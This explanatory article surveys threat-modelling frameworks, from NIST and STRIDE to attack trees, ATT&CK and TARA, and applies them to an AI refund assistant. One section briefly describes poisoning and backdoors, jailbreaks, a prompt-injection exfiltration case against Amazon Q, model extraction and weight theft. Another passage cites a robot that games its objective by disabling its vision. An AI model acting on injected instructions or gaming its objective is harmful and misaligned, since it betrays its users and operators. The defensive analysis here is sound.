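# Threat modelling for AI systems: joining the causes of failure with who attacks, how and why

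## What a threat model says about causes, attackers and targets

A threat model is a structured account of what can go wrong with a system, who or what could cause it, and what to do about it. Engineers have long written threat models for office networks, power grids and medical devices, and now also write them for AI systems.

Suppose a retailer runs an AI assistant that reads customers' emails and can issue refunds, and it pays a refund to someone who never bought anything. The threat source is whatever started the event, such as a fraudster, an employee who set the refund limit wrongly or a crashed database. An attacker is a person, group or state that deliberately tries to harm, subvert or steal from a system, or to use it for harm. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit or an accident can expose. Here, the assistant might be unable to reliably tell a customer's text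 from its operator's instructions. The failure cause is the fault, mistake, design flaw or interaction that leads to the harm, whether or not anyone intended it, such as the decision to let the assistant pay refunds without a second check. An attacker profile describes an attacker's identity, capability, intent and targets. In this case, it might describe a lone fraudster with a free email account who wants a few hundred dollars from any shop.

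Safety engineers mostly study the causes of failure, while security engineers mostly study attackers, but the two fields overlap. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of a textbook on the subject, describes the goal as a system that stays dependable against "malice, error, or mischance", and only malice requires an attacker.

### Four questions

Threat modelling can start from four questions: "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going ..." and "Did we do a good job?" In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says their wording was developed iteratively between 2006 and 2014, and defends it almost word by word. He prefers "working on" to "building" because it keeps a team focused on what it is changing now, rather than reopening everything already built. "What can go wrong?" avoids a debate about what counts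 as a threat. The third question allows responses other than a fix, such as removing the risky feature, accepting the risk or transferring it to someone else. The fourth, asked once the work is finished, covers both its effectiveness and its efficiency.

For the refund assistant, the first answer might be a sketch of the mailbox, the model and the payment tool. The second would include a payment to the wrong person, and the third would include a cap on refunds. To answer the fourth question, the retailer could check later whether testers or customers found problems the team had missed.

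The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, written by a group of practitioners, phrases the last question as "Did we do a good enough job?" Shostack grants that this suits organisations just starting out, but he thinks it draws attention away from whether the practice improves over the years. Still, the sources largely agree on the four questions. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a public catalogue of techniques for software, groups its entries by them, on the view that most techniques answer at least one.

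None of the four questions is specifically about who the attacker is. "What can go wrong?" covers both floods and foreign intelligence services. That breadth makes it useful in a meeting of people from different fields, but a team can answer it at length without considering what an attacker wants or has the resources to do. Security engineers have added structure to this step with checklists of attack types, such as STRIDE, and with attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal.

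### Why safety and security analysis grew apart

Safety analysts can often estimate how likely an event is by counting past ones. With electricity networks in mind, Pieters, Lukszo and colleagues, in *Reconciling Malicious and Accidental Risk in Cyber Security*, calculate risk, in money per year, as h × V × D, where h is how often a threatening event such as a storm happens, V is the chance that it causes a loss, and D is the damage when it does. An event that happens four times in ten years, causes a loss half the time and costs €1,000 each time gives 0.4 × 0.5 × €1,000, or €200 a year. If sturdier pylons halved V, the expected loss would drop to €100 a year, and the pylons would be worth buying at any price under €100 a year. The calculation works because what the grid operator builds doesn't change how often storms happen.

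When the threat comes from attackers, a new defence can change h. Pieters and colleagues describe attackers as estimating their costs and chance of success from what they know about the system, then deciding where to direct their effort. If a new defence leads them to give up, it saves more than the formula predicts. If they move to a weaker component instead, it saves less. We cannot tell from past records which will happen, because nobody has yet observed the attack rate with the new defence in place. A frequency may still work well enough for undirected threats, such as a computer virus that spreads at random.

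*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about rare events. An accident might trigger a certain failure once in a million uses, while an attacker who controls the trigger can produce it every time. To prevent accidents, developers usually look for the model settings θ that minimise the average loss over the inputs x that people normally send, min_θ E[L(θ, x)], but to resist attacks they minimise the worst-case loss over every input an attacker could send, min_θ max_x L(θ, x). The standard of proof also changes. One successful attack tailored to a proposed defence is often enough to discredit it, whereas a filter that misses some harmful requests may still prevent a lot of accidental harm. Qi and colleagues therefore want researchers to score safety measures separately against ordinary use and against attack, and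 not to dismiss a measure just because someone has found a way round it.

Institutions have reinforced the split between safety and security. The US National Science Foundation excluded protection against adversaries from a funding programme on safe learning systems, while the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, paid for that work separately. Medical device makers already had a risk process for safety, but the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to get cybersecurity explicitly considered. AI developers have shown a similar emphasis on safety. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models, and none of the five were about attacks on AI.

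### One scheme for accidents and attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers deliberate attacks and other causes of failure in one scheme, in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012). The guide, also known as SP 800-30 Revision 1, is written for US federal agencies, but other organisations may use it freely. It starts from the fact that one event can have many sources. A server can go offline because of a denial-of-service attack (a flood of traffic meant to overload it), a malicious administrator, an honest administrator's error, a hardware fault or a power failure.

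NIST sorts threat sources into four kinds:

- Adversarial sources are individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on its computers. They include insiders, competitors and suppliers.
- Accidental sources are people who make mistakes in their everyday work.
- Structural sources are equipment, software or environmental controls that fail through ageing, exhausted resources or conditions beyond what their designers expected.
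- Environmental sources are disasters and outages beyond the organisation's control. NIST puts bombing here, next to floods, so the sorting does not follow intent alone.

An analyst rates adversarial sources on capability, intent and targeting, and the other three kinds on the range of their effects. Each scale has five levels with a score from 0 to 100. In condensed form, with NIST's own words in quotation marks, they run:

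| Level | Capability | Intent | Targeting | Range of effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High (96–100) | "very sophisticated level of expertise"; can create its own openings for continuous, coordinated attacks | Cripple or destroy a core mission from inside the organisation's systems | Persistent pursuit of one organisation, including its staff, suppliers and partners | "sweeping": almost all computing resources |
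| High (80–95) | "sophisticated level of expertise"; several coordinated attacks | Undermine critical parts of a core mission, now or later; "very concerned" about detection | Persistent pursuit of one organisation, after reconnaissance | "extensive": most resources, many of them critical |
| Moderate (21–79) | "moderate resources, expertise, and opportunities"; several attacks | Gain a foothold to take or change specific information, or to disrupt; concerned about detection | Specific valuable organisations, chosen from public information | "wide-ranging": a significant portion, some of it critical |
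| Low (5–20) | "limited resources, expertise, and opportunities" | Take critical information or disrupt, without concern about detection | A class of valuable organisations, then whichever offers an opening | "limited": some resources, none critical |
| Very Low (0–4) | "very limited resources, expertise, and opportunities" | Disrupt or deface, without concern about detection | Perhaps no particular target | "minimal": few resources if any, none critical |

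The middle level covers more than half of the 100 points, so very different attackers can share it. The intent scale also combines the harm an attacker wants with how much they mind being detected, and these do not always rise together. Concern about detection grows up to High, but at Very High the attacker minds detection only as far as it would get in the way of the goal.

The analyst then uses the ratings to work out likelihood in three steps. The first is to judge how likely the event is to begin. For an attack, the analyst considers capability, intent and targeting, and chooses a rating from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". For an accident, the analyst uses historical evidence and other data, and NIST attaches frequencies to the ratings: Very High means more than 100 times a year, Moderate means between one and ten times a year, and Very Low means less than once in ten years. The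 attack scale has no such frequencies, so the shared scheme still treats attacks and accidents differently. The second step is to judge how likely the event is to do harm once it has begun, given the system's vulnerabilities and, for attacks, the attacker's capability again. The third is to combine the two judgements in a lookup table to get an overall likelihood. A further table combines that likelihood with impact, which takes account of the range of effects, to give a level of risk.

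NIST prescribes no formula for combining the three attacker ratings into one likelihood, and the choice of formula can change the result. A slightly older white paper from MITRE, a US research organisation, has scales in almost the same words; its lead author, Deborah Bodeau, also served on the working group behind NIST's guide. The paper, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart's *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, describes an extremist group that wants to disrupt critical infrastructure. The group picks an organisation known for poor security so that it can save its few unused exploits (ready-made ways of using a vulnerability). On the paper's five-point scales, it scores 3 for capability, 5 for intent and 4 for targeting. One organisation might take the highest score, 5, as its threat level, and another the lowest, 3. The paper allows both methods, provided that each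 organisation uses the same one for all its attackers.

That freedom changes the result in NIST's tables. Suppose two analysts have the same facts about the same group, and both judge that an attack, once begun, has a Moderate chance of doing harm and that the impact would be High. The analyst who goes by the highest rating enters Very High for the chance that the attack begins, and gets a High overall likelihood and a High risk. The analyst who goes by the lowest enters Moderate and gets Moderate for both. NIST describes its likelihoods as scores based on evidence, experience and judgement, and cautions that risk assessments are often not precise instruments.

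The scores also go out of date, because attackers respond to defences. NIST calls this threat shifting. An attacker can delay, choose a less protected target, commit more resources or change method, so a rating made before a new defence was added may no longer hold.

NIST's four kinds of threat source have no clear place for an AI system that pursues the wrong objective. Qi and colleagues mention a robot whose goal is a room free of mess, and which meets that goal by disabling its own vision so that it finds none. Nobody attacked the robot, no user made a mistake, and no part wore out. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) classes such misaligned objectives as safety problems, along with errors in a system's specification. An analyst using NIST's scheme would probably have to file them under structural failure, which NIST wrote with failing equipment and software in mind.

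### How attackers reach an AI system

The main attacks on AI systems call for different kinds of access, and so for different attacker profiles.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data before the model is trained on it. By altering even a small portion, the attacker can make the trained model fail on chosen inputs, or can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present.

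An attacker can manipulate the inputs to a finished model. Small changes to an ordinary image can make a classifier mislabel it, and researchers call such images adversarial examples. The equivalent for chatbots is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safety training.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user or operator. The attacker needs no account on the system. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration against Amazon's business assistant, Q, in which injected text led the assistant to produce a malicious link. When the user clicked the link, it sent their chat history to the attacker's server.

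In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to imitate its answers. The questioning looks much like ordinary customer use. The copy is approximate, and its quality depends on how many answers the attacker can gather.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Stealing them gives an attacker the original model, which anyone with the file and enough computing power can run without the developer's filters or monitoring. The thief usually has to break into the developer's systems or get help from an insider, so this attack resembles conventional espionage more than the others do.

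The result of an attack can look exactly like an accident. Lin and colleagues give the example of a message from Alice to Bob that arrives altered. If noise on the line altered it, a checksum will reveal the damage. Alice sends a short number computed from the message, and Bob computes it again and compares the results. If an eavesdropper, Eve, altered the message, she can recompute the checksum too, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key Eve does not have.

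The retailer with the refund assistant is in Bob's position. If the assistant paid the wrong person because it misread a clumsy email, the retailer can lower the error rate by collecting similar emails and retraining the model on them. If the email carried hidden instructions, retraining helps only until the fraudster finds a wording that works, and each new attempt takes almost no effort. The better remedy is to limit what an email can trigger, for instance by having ordinary software issue a refund only if it matches an order, and only to the card that paid for that order. That rule would also stop many wrong payments caused by honest misreadings, much as Alice's secret-key code also detects noise.

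## Established security frameworks and what they ask about the attacker

The retailer found its refund rule by looking at the system, but it could also have started with the fraudster, the money, or frauds that other shops have suffered. Security engineers have built frameworks around each of these starting points, and the choice of starting point largely determines how much an analysis covers who might attack, with what means and why.

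### STRIDE and the system diagram

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, which a development team applies to a diagram of its own software. Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder devised it at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for:

- Spoofing, which is pretending to be another person or system
- Tampering with data or code
- Repudiation, where someone denies having done something and nobody can prove otherwise
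- Information disclosure to people who should not have it
- Denial of service, which makes a system unusable for others
- Elevation of privilege, where someone manages to do things they have no permission to do

*Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes how the company's teams used the list. A team first draws a data-flow diagram with four kinds of element: external entities (such as customers and other companies' systems), processes (running code), data stores, and the data flows between them. Dotted lines mark trust boundaries, where the two sides operate with different privileges. A typical diagram has between 10 and 150 elements.

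The team then checks each element for the threats that its kind tends to face. A process can face all six. Data flows and data stores usually face tampering, disclosure and denial of service, while external entities usually face spoofing and repudiation. Stores that hold logs also raise repudiation problems. When the team finds a threat, its best option is to redesign the feature. If it can't, it can use a standard defence, invent a new one (with caution) or accept the risk. At the end, the team checks that the diagram still matches the finished code and that every threat has a response.

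A diagram of the refund assistant might show the customer as an external entity, the mailbox as a data store, the model and the payment tool as processes, and three flows connecting them. That gives 26 things to check: 2 for the customer, 3 for the mailbox, 12 for the two processes and 9 for the three flows. A trust boundary runs between the customer and the mailbox, since anyone may write to the mailbox but only the retailer may approve payments. To check for elevation of privilege at the model, the team asks whether someone who is only permitted to send an email can get a payment approved. By asking this, the team finds prompt injection without having to think about who would do it.

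The procedure does not cover an attacker's identity, skill or aims. Its categories also mostly describe deliberate acts, so an analyst using them could miss a refund limit that an employee sets wrongly. The list fits the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates, and Shostack expects other organisations to extend or replace it. When a reviewer asked for evidence that the approach was the right one, he answered that he claimed only that it was useful.

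A team with 26 answers still has to decide what to fix first. Microsoft had a scoring method for this called DREAD, which the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes in a survey of threat-modelling methods. The team scores each threat on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the scores. The first four scores can be 0, 5 or 10, and the last can be 0, 5, 9 or 10. A flaw that would do the greatest possible damage to the most users, but that hardly anyone could exploit or reproduce, might score 10, 0, 0, 10 and 5, an average of 5. A flaw that scores 5 in every category has the same average, though few managers would treat the two alike. Exploitability also depends on who the attacker is, which DREAD does not record. Shostack objects that the method adds numbers without defining their scales,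 which can make a judgement look like a calculation.

### Attack trees

To build an attack tree, the analyst starts with the attacker's goal at the top, puts the ways of reaching it underneath, and breaks each of those down further (Schneier, 1999, *Attack Trees*). Most branch points are OR nodes, where any one branch is enough, but at an AND node the attacker needs all of them.

His example is a safe. He prices a bribe at $20,000 and threats at $60,000, and warns readers not to take the numbers as real. With illustrative costs for the other branches, the tree looks like this:

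- Open the safe (OR)
  - Cut it open: $10,000, needs special equipment
  - Pick the lock: $30,000, needs special equipment
  - Sabotage the installation so that it opens easily later: $100,000
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe: $20,000
      - Threaten: $60,000
      - Blackmail: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen in on a conversation: $20,000, needs special equipment
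        - Get the owner to say the combination: $40,000

The analyst works up from the bottom of the tree. An AND node costs the sum of its branches, so eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, so getting the combination from the owner costs $20,000, the price of a bribe. The bribe is also the cheapest way to learn the combination, so that node costs $20,000 too. The cheapest of the four branches at the top is cutting the safe open, which costs $10,000.

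An attacker without special equipment cannot cut the safe open, pick the lock or eavesdrop, so the cheapest attack is the $20,000 bribe. Schneier then supposes that the owner's employer pays more, which raises the necessary bribe to $80,000. The cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the attacker can hire thugs for that amount instead.

So far the attack tree covers only attacks. Schneier says analysts must combine it with what they know about the attackers they fear. Organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison, terrorists may be willing to die, and bored graduate students studying a system don't usually resort to bribery or blackmail.

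A burglar who has $50,000 and no fear of the police has three branches left: cutting ($10,000), bribery ($20,000) and picking ($30,000). The burglar could afford either half of the eavesdropping attack, but not both. A spy might have plenty of money but need to make sure that nobody ever learns of the theft. Cutting leaves a hole, and bribes, threats and blackmail all leave a witness, so the spy's cheapest attack is to pick the lock for $30,000.

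Suppose the owner can afford only one improvement. A thicker door that costs $150,000 to cut through would raise the cost of the burglar's cheapest attack from $10,000 to $20,000, but wouldn't affect the spy's. A better lock that costs $90,000 to pick would raise the cost of the spy's cheapest attack from $30,000 to $60,000 and leave the burglar's unchanged. To choose between them, the owner has to decide whether to expect the burglar or the spy.

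The costs in an attack tree can also depend on the attacker. *An Alternative*, a passage in a handbook about securing servers, notes that its dollar figures assume an attacker who hires others for each task. For a skilled attacker who works alone, hours may be a better measure.

*Cyber Threat Metrics* (Mateski, Trevino and colleagues, 2012), from the US government research centre Sandia National Laboratories, takes the pruning further. It sorts attackers into eight levels and counts how many of the scenarios in a tree each level could carry out. In one invented case with ten scenarios, the most capable level could carry out nine and the least capable three, so nearly any attacker is a worry. In another, the top two levels could carry out five each, while three of the bottom four could carry out none. An organisation in the second case could concentrate on a few strong attackers.

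Attack trees can also correct a team's sense of which attacks matter most. Schneier's tree for PGP, an email encryption program, shows that the length of the encryption key, which people generally worried about, hardly matters because it is much easier to record what the victim types. But a tree shows only the attacks that somebody thought of, so he recommends passing it to other people over several months to catch omissions. A door that the owner forgets to lock won't appear, because every branch leads to an attacker's goal.

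### PASTA and OCTAVE

PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, combines diagrams and attack trees in a longer procedure that starts from what a business wants to achieve. Tony UcedaVélez and Marco Morana developed it in the early 2010s. It has seven stages, shown here for the refund assistant:

1. Define the objectives: pay genuine refunds quickly and lose little to fraud.
2. Define the technical scope: the mailbox, the model, the payment tool and the services they depend on.
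3. Decompose the application into its users, data flows and trust boundaries.
4. Analyse the threats, using the retailer's own logs and reports of attacks on similar systems.
5. Find the vulnerabilities and match them to those threats.
6. Model the attacks, usually with attack trees, and test whether they would work.
7. Estimate the risk and the impact on the business, then choose countermeasures.

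The analyst first considers attackers in the fourth stage, asking who has been attacking similar systems and what they wanted. In the sixth, the analyst considers attackers' capability to work out which attack paths are feasible. A retailer that skips the research for stage four can still complete the other six stages, but it will have ranked its risks by impact and vulnerability alone.

OCTAVE (Operationally Critical Threat, Asset, and Vulnerability Evaluation) starts from the information an organisation most needs to protect. The Software Engineering Institute designed it for an organisation's own staff to carry out in workshops. *Introducing OCTAVE Allegro* (Caralli, Stevens and colleagues, 2007) presents a streamlined version with eight steps. Staff agree how they will measure harm, describe an information asset, and list its "containers", meaning the computers, papers and people that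 hold it. They then write down areas of concern, expand them into threat scenarios, work out the consequences, score the risks and choose what to do about them.

Each threat scenario names the asset, the actor, the means of access, the motive and the outcome. Motive is either deliberate or accidental, so the same form covers a fraudster and a careless employee, but it doesn't record whether the fraudster wants money or revenge. Technical faults and natural disasters have their own branches. The score depends mainly on harm. Staff rank the kinds of harm they care about and multiply each rank by 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high impact. If the retailer gives reputation a rank of 5 and money a rank of 4, a fraud with low impact on reputation and medium impact on money adds (5 × 1) + (4 × 2) = 13 points. Estimating probability and judging the attacker's ability are both optional.

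Microsoft once put assets first as well. The six-step process in *Threat Modeling*, its older guide to protecting web applications, begins with identifying them. A later Microsoft column, *Security Briefs*, compares this with thinking about what you want to protect in your house. But it warns that some teams use "asset" for any box in their diagram, such as a web server, when the word should mean something an attacker wants to read, alter or block.

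### Frameworks built from past intrusions

Analysts who investigate break-ins have more evidence about attackers than designers do, and they have built frameworks to organise it. In 2011 Lockheed Martin, a US defence contractor, published the Cyber Kill Chain, which divides an intrusion into seven stages. A spy who wants an AI developer's model weights might go through them like this:

1. Reconnaissance: find out which employees work with the weights.
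2. Weaponisation: build a document that contains an exploit.
3. Delivery: email it to one of them.
4. Exploitation: the exploit runs when the employee opens the document.
5. Installation: the malicious software makes itself a permanent home on the computer.
6. Command and control: it contacts the spy's server for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the spy finds the weights and copies them out.

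The spy has to complete every stage, so the defender needs to break only one. For each stage, the defender lists ways to detect, block or slow the attack, and looks for gaps. The defender also compares intrusions. If two share an email address, a piece of code and a server, the same group is probably behind both, and the defender can look for the features the group tends to reuse.

The attacker's aims appear only at the end of the chain. The model also fits some attackers much better than others. An employee who already has access to the weights can go almost directly to the seventh stage, and a fraudster who hides instructions in an email to the refund assistant doesn't need to install anything.

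The Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013, describes every malicious event by four corners: adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. An investigator fills in the known corners and uses them to find the others. A malicious program on the victim's computer (capability) leads to the server it contacts (infrastructure), and other computers that contact that server may belong to further victims. What the victims have in common can suggest what the adversary wants. The model also separates the operator who carries out the attack from the customer who benefits, since a criminal may steal data on a government's behalf. It gives identity and intent more prominence than most frameworks do, but the adversary corner often stays blank for a long time, and an investigator can do little until an attack has left traces.

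MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers have done. It sorts their behaviour into tactics, which are short-term aims such as getting into a network or stealing passwords, and techniques, which are ways of achieving those aims. It also lists known groups and the techniques investigators have seen each one use. A bank might look up the groups that have robbed other banks, list all their techniques and check which it could detect or stop. *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) sets out a process for adding the catalogue to whatever threat-modelling method an organisation already uses. MITRE also keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems.

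The listed techniques show roughly what a group can do, though it may have abilities that nobody has observed yet. ATT&CK covers long-term aims in less detail. A blackmailer, a spy and a bored teenager might all share the tactic "steal passwords".

### Intel's library of attackers

Intel's approach started with the attackers. In 2005 its security staff looked for existing definitions of attackers, found none detailed enough, and wrote their own. Casey (2007) explains in *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* that colleagues had been using words such as "spy" and "hacker" in different senses, and kept renegotiating them halfway through a project. They also tended to devote too many resources to attackers who were getting publicity, which he calls the "TV news effect".

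The library contains 22 archetypes, among them the competitor, the mobster, the government spy and the disgruntled employee. Eight attributes distinguish them. Intent is hostile or non-hostile, and access is internal or external. Outcome is what the agent hopes to achieve, such as gaining a business advantage or embarrassing the company, and objective is what they do to the asset to achieve it, such as copying or destroying it. Limits are the laws and codes of conduct the agent respects. Resources range from those of a lone individual to those of a government, and skill ranges from none to "adept". Visibility is whether the agent wants to hide their name, the whole attack, or nothing.

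The untrained employee, the reckless employee and the information partner (an outside auditor, for instance) are archetypes of people who intend to protect the company but damage it by mistake. Some Intel departments added fires, floods and pandemics to the list. As a result, a list that began with attackers covers more kinds of cause than STRIDE does.

A risk manager can start with an asset, ask which attributes someone would need to threaten it, and look up who has them. Intel built the Threat Agent Risk Assessment, or TARA, to rank the results. (MITRE has a different method with the same initials.) *TARA (the Threat Agent Risk Assessment)* (2011) describes two more libraries, one of attackers' objectives and usual methods and one of known vulnerabilities. Analysts rate the risk from each agent and set aside the agents whose risk is below an acceptable level. For the rest, they list objectives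 and likely methods, and compare these with the company's vulnerabilities and existing controls. The output, according to Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010), is a digest of "only those exposures most likely to occur". Intel treats the complete libraries as confidential, so outsiders can copy the procedure but can't check the rankings.

Casey (2015), in *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense*, reports that using TARA persuaded his team to consider motivation. They had deliberately left it out at first because they thought an attack for fame and an attack for money call for the same defence. Mobsters generally take only what they can easily turn into cash, and people who want notoriety ignore assets that would bring them no publicity. A spy with an ideological motive may work quietly for years, while a vandal attacks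 hard and soon loses interest. Knowing an attacker's motivation can also suggest a non-technical defence, such as counselling for an employee who is becoming bitter.

The team settled on ten motivations, including accident and coercion. They also found, unexpectedly, that they needed to distinguish an organisation's motive, which largely determines whom it attacks, from the motives of the individual doing the work, which affect what that person does. Casey suggests this difference may explain why earlier attempts to assign motives to whole organisations predicted their attacks badly.

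### Grading attackers by strength

By contrast, Sandia's *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) grades attackers on eight levels by what they can do, and leaves out their names and political goals. One reason is that most detailed information about the strongest attackers is classified. Using the levels, an intelligence agency can tell a power company to prepare for a Level 2 attacker without revealing which group it has in mind. The levels run from 1, the most capable, to 8, and combine resources (technical staff, knowledge and access) with commitment (intensity, stealth and the time an attacker can spend preparing).

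Mateski and colleagues add that labels such as "hackers" and "nation states" reinforce what analysts already believe about motives and resources. Grades avoid that, but the researchers acknowledge that each grade combines several attributes, so the scale has no level for an attacker with strong capability and little interest, or the reverse. MITRE's separate scores for capability, intent and targeting can describe both.

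IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems such as those in power stations and factories, builds similar grades into its requirements:

| Security level | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or coincidental violation | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
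| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

The operator of a plant divides it into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between them. After assessing the risks, the operator sets a target security level for each zone and conduit, chooses equipment that can meet it, and checks what level the finished installation achieves. The visitors' wireless network might need only level 1, while the system that can shut down a turbine might need level 3 or 4. An engineer who buys a "level 3" controller is therefore making an assumption about attackers, perhaps without realising it.

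Level 1 includes people who do damage through carelessness, so the scale covers accidents as well as attacks. Above level 1, all four properties rise together or stay the same. The extremist group in MITRE's example, with middling capability and the strongest possible intent, doesn't fit any row. An operator that plans for level 3 underrates the group's determination, while one that plans for level 4 spends money defending against resources the group lacks.

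### Where to start

STRIDE and TARA both come from large technology companies, but they have opposite starting points. Microsoft chose STRIDE's for a practical reason. Microsoft's *The Trouble with Threat Modeling* (2007) explains that the company asked the team building each feature to model the threats to it, rather than leaving the job to a central group of experts. This got everyone thinking about security early, but most of them were not security specialists and needed detailed instructions. Telling them to "think like an attacker" worked for some, but others had trouble with it.

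Shostack, who was in charge of the method at Microsoft, argues that the advice to think like an attacker fails because most people don't know how an attacker thinks. In *Think Like An Attacker?* (2008), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, he compares it to telling someone to think like a professional chef. Few people know how a chef plans a menu or gets a hundred dinners out in an hour, and the instruction doesn't teach them. He would rather start with the engineers' own software, which they do know. He also found that many were embarrassed to admit they couldn't think like an attacker, because their colleagues made it sound natural.

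Shostack (2014) doesn't think that giving engineers a list of attackers solves the problem. In *Attacker Lists*, he reprints several lists and says that many projects built on them have floundered. Teams get stuck arguing about details, such as whether a terrorist has a government sponsor and can use that government's laboratories. To settle such questions, a team would have to research its attackers, ideally through interviews, as thoroughly as product designers research their customers.

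Between 1999 and 2003, a Microsoft group used FBI data on attacks to write a set of detailed fictional attackers. One of them, JoLynn "NightLily" Dobney, is a computer technician who repeatedly knocked her local library offline over a 25-cent late fee. The description is vivid, but an engineer at the library would still have to work out what to change in the software.

Lists of attackers also have gaps. In *Who Are We Kidding with Attacker-Centered Threat Modeling?*, Shostack describes reading about the tricks children use to get round Apple's limits on screen time and realising that none of the lists he had collected included children. The lists left out former partners too, who may know the victim's passwords and share their devices. Knowing a great deal about one group can make analysts overlook others, or expect the group to repeat its past methods. Another of his posts, *Modeling Attackers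 and Their Motives*, gives the example of the CIA, which failed to predict the collapse of the Soviet Union despite its large staff and budget.

One of the best replies to his 2008 post came from John Kelsey, who had worked as a security consultant. Kelsey wrote that designers tend to like their systems and spend their time thinking of reasons why attacks are impossible. He often found serious problems just by sitting down with a designer and asking "why can't I do X". The designers usually had all the information they needed, but had never looked at it that way. But asking such questions takes a suspicious frame of mind more than a profile of any particular attacker, so a team could ask them while going through a STRIDE diagram.

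The stronger case for starting with attackers is that a team can't otherwise decide what to fix first. In *Practical Threat Modeling*, Potter (2016) has teams write each threat as a sentence in which an actor does something to an asset, with some outcome, for some motive. Several brainstorming sessions might produce 50 to 200 threats, which is too many to use, so the team cuts them to between five and 20. It merges duplicates, then ranks the rest by impact, existing defences and how likely the actor is to carry out the attack. The team has little basis for judging that likelihood if it hasn't identified an actor. Casey makes a similar argument for Intel, where money for defence is limited and publicity distorts how people spend it. He credits clear, consistent definitions of threats with a 60% cut in the time spent on risk management, although the time saved doesn't show that the rankings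 became more accurate.

Potter also concedes that the actor can sometimes be left out. If a state, a criminal gang and an insider could all knock out the same router in the same way, he would merge the three threats into one, unless the team was really worried about the motive. He treats motive as optional in general.

Much of the disagreement comes from the two companies' situations. Microsoft sold the same software to hospitals, armies and teenagers, and Shostack notes that estimating attackers' resources and motives is hard when customers face such different threats. Intel was protecting only itself. The size of a fix also matters. Microsoft encouraged teams to treat threats as bugs, and a team can spend an afternoon fixing a bug without knowing who would have exploited it, but an organisation deciding whether to spend millions on keeping out foreign intelligence services needs to know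 who is likely to attack it.

AI developers are in both positions. They release models to millions of people whose enemies they can't list, and they also guard a few very valuable files that particular states and competitors might want. For the first job, it seems better to start with the system diagram. For the second, it is hard to set a budget without a view of the attacker, though that view may be wrong. In its handbook on building secure systems, Google calls predicting future security catastrophes "mostly a guessing game", even for experts, but still offers three frameworks for understanding attackers.

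### The frameworks side by side

Organisations often have to combine these methods. When the US Department of Homeland Security wanted a threat model for banks and other financial firms, Bodeau, McCollum and Fox (2018), in *Cyber Threat Modeling*, surveyed the existing frameworks, including STRIDE, OCTAVE, ATT&CK and Intel's library. They found none sufficient and extended one to make a new framework. In the table, "none" means the standard procedure has no step for the item, though an analyst can add one.

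| Framework | Cause of failure | Identity | Capability | Intent | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Design flaws, under six kinds of threat | None | None | None | Each element of the system diagram |
| Attack trees | Deliberate attacks | None until the analyst adds attackers | Cost, skill and equipment for each step | The goal at the top; appetite for risk prunes branches | Whatever the goal concerns |
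| PASTA | Vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit | Likely attackers, from research in stage 4 | Practicable attack paths, in stage 6 | Likely motives, from research in stage 4 | Systems that matter to business objectives |
| OCTAVE Allegro | Attacks, accidents, technical faults and disasters | The actor, in broad terms | None | Deliberate or accidental | An information asset and its containers |
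| Cyber Kill Chain | Deliberate intrusions | Groups, from features that intrusions share | Tools and methods at each stage | The final stage only | An organisation's network |
| Diamond Model | Deliberate intrusions | Operator and customer | Tools and methods in the event | Inferred from the choice of victim | The victim |
| MITRE ATT&CK | Deliberate attacks | Known groups | Techniques seen in past attacks | Short-term aims | Types of system; past victims of each group |
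| Intel's library and TARA | Attacks and honest mistakes; disasters in some departments | 22 archetypes | Resources, skill and access | Outcome, objective, limits and, since 2015, motivation | The company's assets and vulnerabilities |
| Sandia's levels | Deliberate attacks | None, on purpose | Staff, knowledge, access, stealth and time | Intensity, but not the goal | None |
| IEC 62443 levels | Carelessness at level 1, attacks above it | None | Means, resources and skills | Strength of motivation, but not the goal | Each zone or conduit |

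## Methods that analyse accidents and attacks together

OCTAVE and Intel's library put accidents and attacks on the same list, but a list doesn't show how the two combine. For example, a burglar may get in only because an employee forgot to lock a door. A joint analysis puts accidental causes and deliberate attacks in one model to look for such combinations. The main methods all started in safety engineering, and researchers added attackers later.

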